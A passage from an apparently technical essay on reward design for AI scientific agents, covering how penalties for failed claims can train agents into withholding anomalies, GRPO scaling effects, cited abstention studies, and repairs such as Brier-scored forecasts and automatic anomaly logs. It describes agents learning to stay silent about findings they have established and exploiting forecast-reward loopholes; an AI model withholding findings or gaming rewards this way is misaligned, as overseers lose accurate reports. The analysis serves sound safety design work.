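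Larger replications remove the cause of this problem but require more resources. Raising R also helps because it lowers the threshold, which depends on F relative to R. If a confirmed violation earned 1,000 and F stayed at 20, the threshold would fall to 0.02.

### How training can overshoot into silence

A perfectly informed agent would report only the anomalies above the threshold. A learning agent has to learn this from its rewards, and it may end up reporting none.

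Suppose a fifth of the anomalies an agent sees are strong, with a q of 0.30, and the rest are weak, with a q of 0.05. The average q is still 0.10. With F at 20 and free checks, reporting a strong anomaly earns 16 units on average, and reporting a weak one loses 14.

| Policy | Average reward per anomaly |
|---|---|
| Report everything | −8 |
| Report nothing | 0 |
| Report only strong anomalies | 3.2 |

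An agent that starts by reporting everything can increase its reward by learning to tell strong anomalies from weak ones, or simply by reporting less of everything. Reporting less is the simpler change and achieves most of the improvement from −8 to 3.2, but the agent ends up reporting nothing.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed this problem in models that answer questions. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining to answer earns nothing. The gate uses the same rule, with λ equal to F/R, and has the same threshold, λ/(1 + λ). They proved that training can drive a model towards declining every question when three conditions hold. Declining must be an action the model chooses during training, answering every question must lose on average, and the model must base its choices on a limited signal shared by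 all questions, so that training it to decline one question affects the others. With q at 0.10, reporting every anomaly loses on average in the gate once F exceeds about 11.

Recovery is slow because the size of each update depends on how often the model still answers. If it answers with probability p, the update to its tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Designers commonly penalise drift from the starting model, which pulls the model back towards answering, but Che and colleagues showed that this pull contains the same factor and so also fades. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative value to zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

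The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties on the hard questions had caused it to stop. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained only once, also stopped answering within ten updates, and it took about 6,000 more before it began answering many of the questions again.

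A collapse this fast would be especially harmful when verdicts are slow. Penalties for weak archive claims start to arrive after two days, so they could stop the agent from making claims about its own apparatus long before the first instrument verdict arrives on day 200. An agent that makes no claims receives no further verdicts that might correct it.

GRPO can distort the threshold too, because it usually divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight makes a claim and the other seven stay silent and score zero. The claim scores −20 if replicators reject it and 100 if they confirm it, but after the division these scores become −2.65 and +2.65. The sizes of R and F no longer matter, so an F of 1 would have the same effect as an F of 20, and training favours reporting only when q is above 0.50. The agent would learn to withhold the strong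 anomalies in the example. Leaving out the division restores the intended threshold but doesn't prevent the collapse, since the runs on trivia questions collapsed without it.

### Repairs and successes in question answering

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and refusals but no right answers, and in those groups a refusal always scores above average. With small training batches, the model soon declined every question. After training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.0% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, and the share it answered correctly had fallen from 23.0% to 11.9%.

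Their fix rewards a refusal only if no attempt in the group is right. In the first stage of training, half of the questions reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, which gives the model time to learn what it can answer. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. However, the refusal rule would be risky in a replication gate. If replicators test a group's shared claim once and miss a real violation, every attempt that reported it fails, and the rule rewards those that didn't.

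*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for refusing to the difficulty of the question. If a share p̂ of the answers in a group are right, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the credit for each refusal. It does this after GRPO's scaling, because changing the reward itself weakened the credit for rare right answers. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but with one training run per method, and chance could easily produce that margin. The adjustment turns negative above a success rate of 0.50, so in a gate with F at 20 it would add credit for silence about anomalies with a q between 0.17 and 0.50. To avoid this, a designer would have to lower the point where the adjustment changes sign to 0.17.

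The plain +1, 0, −1 reward has also worked well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Refusals became rarer during training in groups that contained a right answer, so the model was learning when to refuse. Results were worse on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it declined about 91% of the questions.

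The average score for answering may explain much of this difference. When given documents, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG even before training, so answering every question already had a positive average score. In the tests by Gao and colleagues on Natural Questions, both models started with more wrong answers than right ones. The studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But under a gate with a q of 0.10 and an F of 20, reporting anomalies would also start with a negative average score.

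All of these experiments use short questions with known answers, which the trainers could score immediately. A scientific agent chooses what to look at, receives verdicts on its claims late, and can omit a finding without formally declining to report it. Che and colleagues limited the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing, and didn't test refusals in free text. Their results show that collapse is a serious risk for a gate with a penalty, but can't establish how likely it is.

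A designer could test for withheld anomalies by using forced answers, as before. After training, the agent would explore simulated rooms like those in LongChang, where the designer knows the altered law. If the agent reported nothing, the designer would check its notes and ask it directly whether anything unusual had happened. If it could then describe the law and cite experiments it had run that supported it, the agent would have established the anomaly and withheld it.

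### Why scientists avoid risky projects

Scientists also respond to the risk of failure by choosing safer projects, although these studies did not measure how many anomalies went unreported. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, modelled a scientific community that can see a researcher's results but not the effort or risk behind them. The community therefore cannot tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher did not work hard. Rewarding only success encourages effort but makes risky projects a threat to a researcher's livelihood, while protecting researchers from the consequences of failure weakens their incentive to work. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that the incentives scientists are willing to impose on themselves are too weak to motivate the risks that would best speed up progress.

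A claim that fails replication is ambiguous in the same way, since the agent may have been careless or the replicators may have missed a real effect. But an agent has no livelihood to protect, and a standard learner maximises its average reward, so the variance of a risky claim deters it only by making learning noisier. The designer can also read the agent's logs and see much of the effort that a scientific community can't see. Both differences should make the problem easier for the designer of a gate than for a funding agency.

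Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it, and this could happen in training. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories over 1,000 rounds in which successful research strategies spread. The larger the reward for a risky success, the more likely the community was to end up taking risks. This supports raising R for important violations, though the simulation assumes that someone can identify risky work to reward it.

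Data on real careers fit this picture. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that scientists pass up most opportunities for high-risk work, but that prize winners in biomedicine and chemistry use rare, risky strategies more often than their colleagues. But comparing winners with everyone else leaves out those who took risks and failed. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry isn't sure that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries.

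### Paying for honest forecasts

The simplest way to keep agents reporting is to leave F at zero and limit the number of claims. An agent that may file ten claims a month does best by filing its ten strongest, even if all of them are weak. This avoids both the flood of claims and the reporting threshold, but loses any genuine anomaly that the agent ranks below its top ten.

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes the option of silence during training. The model answers every question and also gives a probability p that its answer is right. It receives a reward for right answers and a second reward for the forecast,

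1 − (Y − p)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, and the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. The designer applies a threshold to the forecasts only after training. With this method, the share of questions on which the small model's forecast passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the forecasts from the model's internal state with a simple added component, so they didn't test forecasts that the model writes in words.

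In a gate, the agent would attach a forecast of the verdict to every discrepancy it found. A reward for the forecast alone would leave a loophole. A worthless claim with a forecast of zero earns the full score of 1, while an honest forecast of 0.50 earns only 0.75 on average. To close a similar loophole, Che and colleagues give more weight to right answers than to forecasts. A designer could also pay only for improvement on a standard forecast p₀:

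100 · [(Y − p₀)² − (Y − p)²]

An honest forecast then earns 100(q − p₀)² on average, which is never negative. If p₀ is 0.01, a worthless claim earns 0.01, and a claim with a q of 0.50 earns 24.

Scoring a forecast still requires replicators to check the claim. If they checked only claims with high forecasts, the agent could avoid being found wrong by always forecasting low, so they would have to check some low-forecast claims at random. The forecast predicts the replicators' verdict, not whether the law fails. If an effect is so small that replicators would confirm it only 14% of the time, an agent certain of the effect should still forecast 0.14, which looks like doubt. The agent should therefore also report how likely it thinks the law is to fail, although the gate can't score that number.

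### Small rewards and separate records

The designer can instead give a small reward b for any checkable report, whatever the verdict. If the agent receives b with the verdict and checks are free, the threshold falls to (F − b)/(R + F). With b set to 4, the agent that lost 3.2 units by reporting a real correlation of 0.08 would gain 0.8. It would still lose about 15 by reporting a claim with a q of 0.01.

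If the designer gives b immediately but deducts F after 200 days, a b of only 2.7 cancels the whole penalty at a discount factor of 0.99 per day. Agents then gain from every report, and the flood of reports returns. To qualify for b, a report should include raw data from logs that the agent can't edit, and rerunning the analysis should reproduce the discrepancy. Reports from a faulty balance would still pass this test after every weighing, so the designer should give b only once for each kind of discrepancy.

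Software could also record anomalies without the agent having to claim them. It would compare each measurement with the relevant law's prediction and log every large discrepancy, with no reward or penalty for the agent. In the earlier example of 10,000 tests, the log would have about 11 entries, few enough for people or another agent to review. Such a log could have preserved the restart that Gemini-3.7-Flash didn't pursue. It would also suit cases like OPERA's, in which a team wants others to examine a discrepancy it can't explain, without having to bet on the outcome.

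The software can only detect departures from predictions that someone has given it, and it can't record a measurement that the agent never makes. If instrument claims earn no reward, the agent may stop using its apparatus, and the designer couldn't tell from an empty log whether the law held or the agent had stopped measuring. The designer would have to schedule some of the measurements in advance, including ones that the agent expects to be uneventful.
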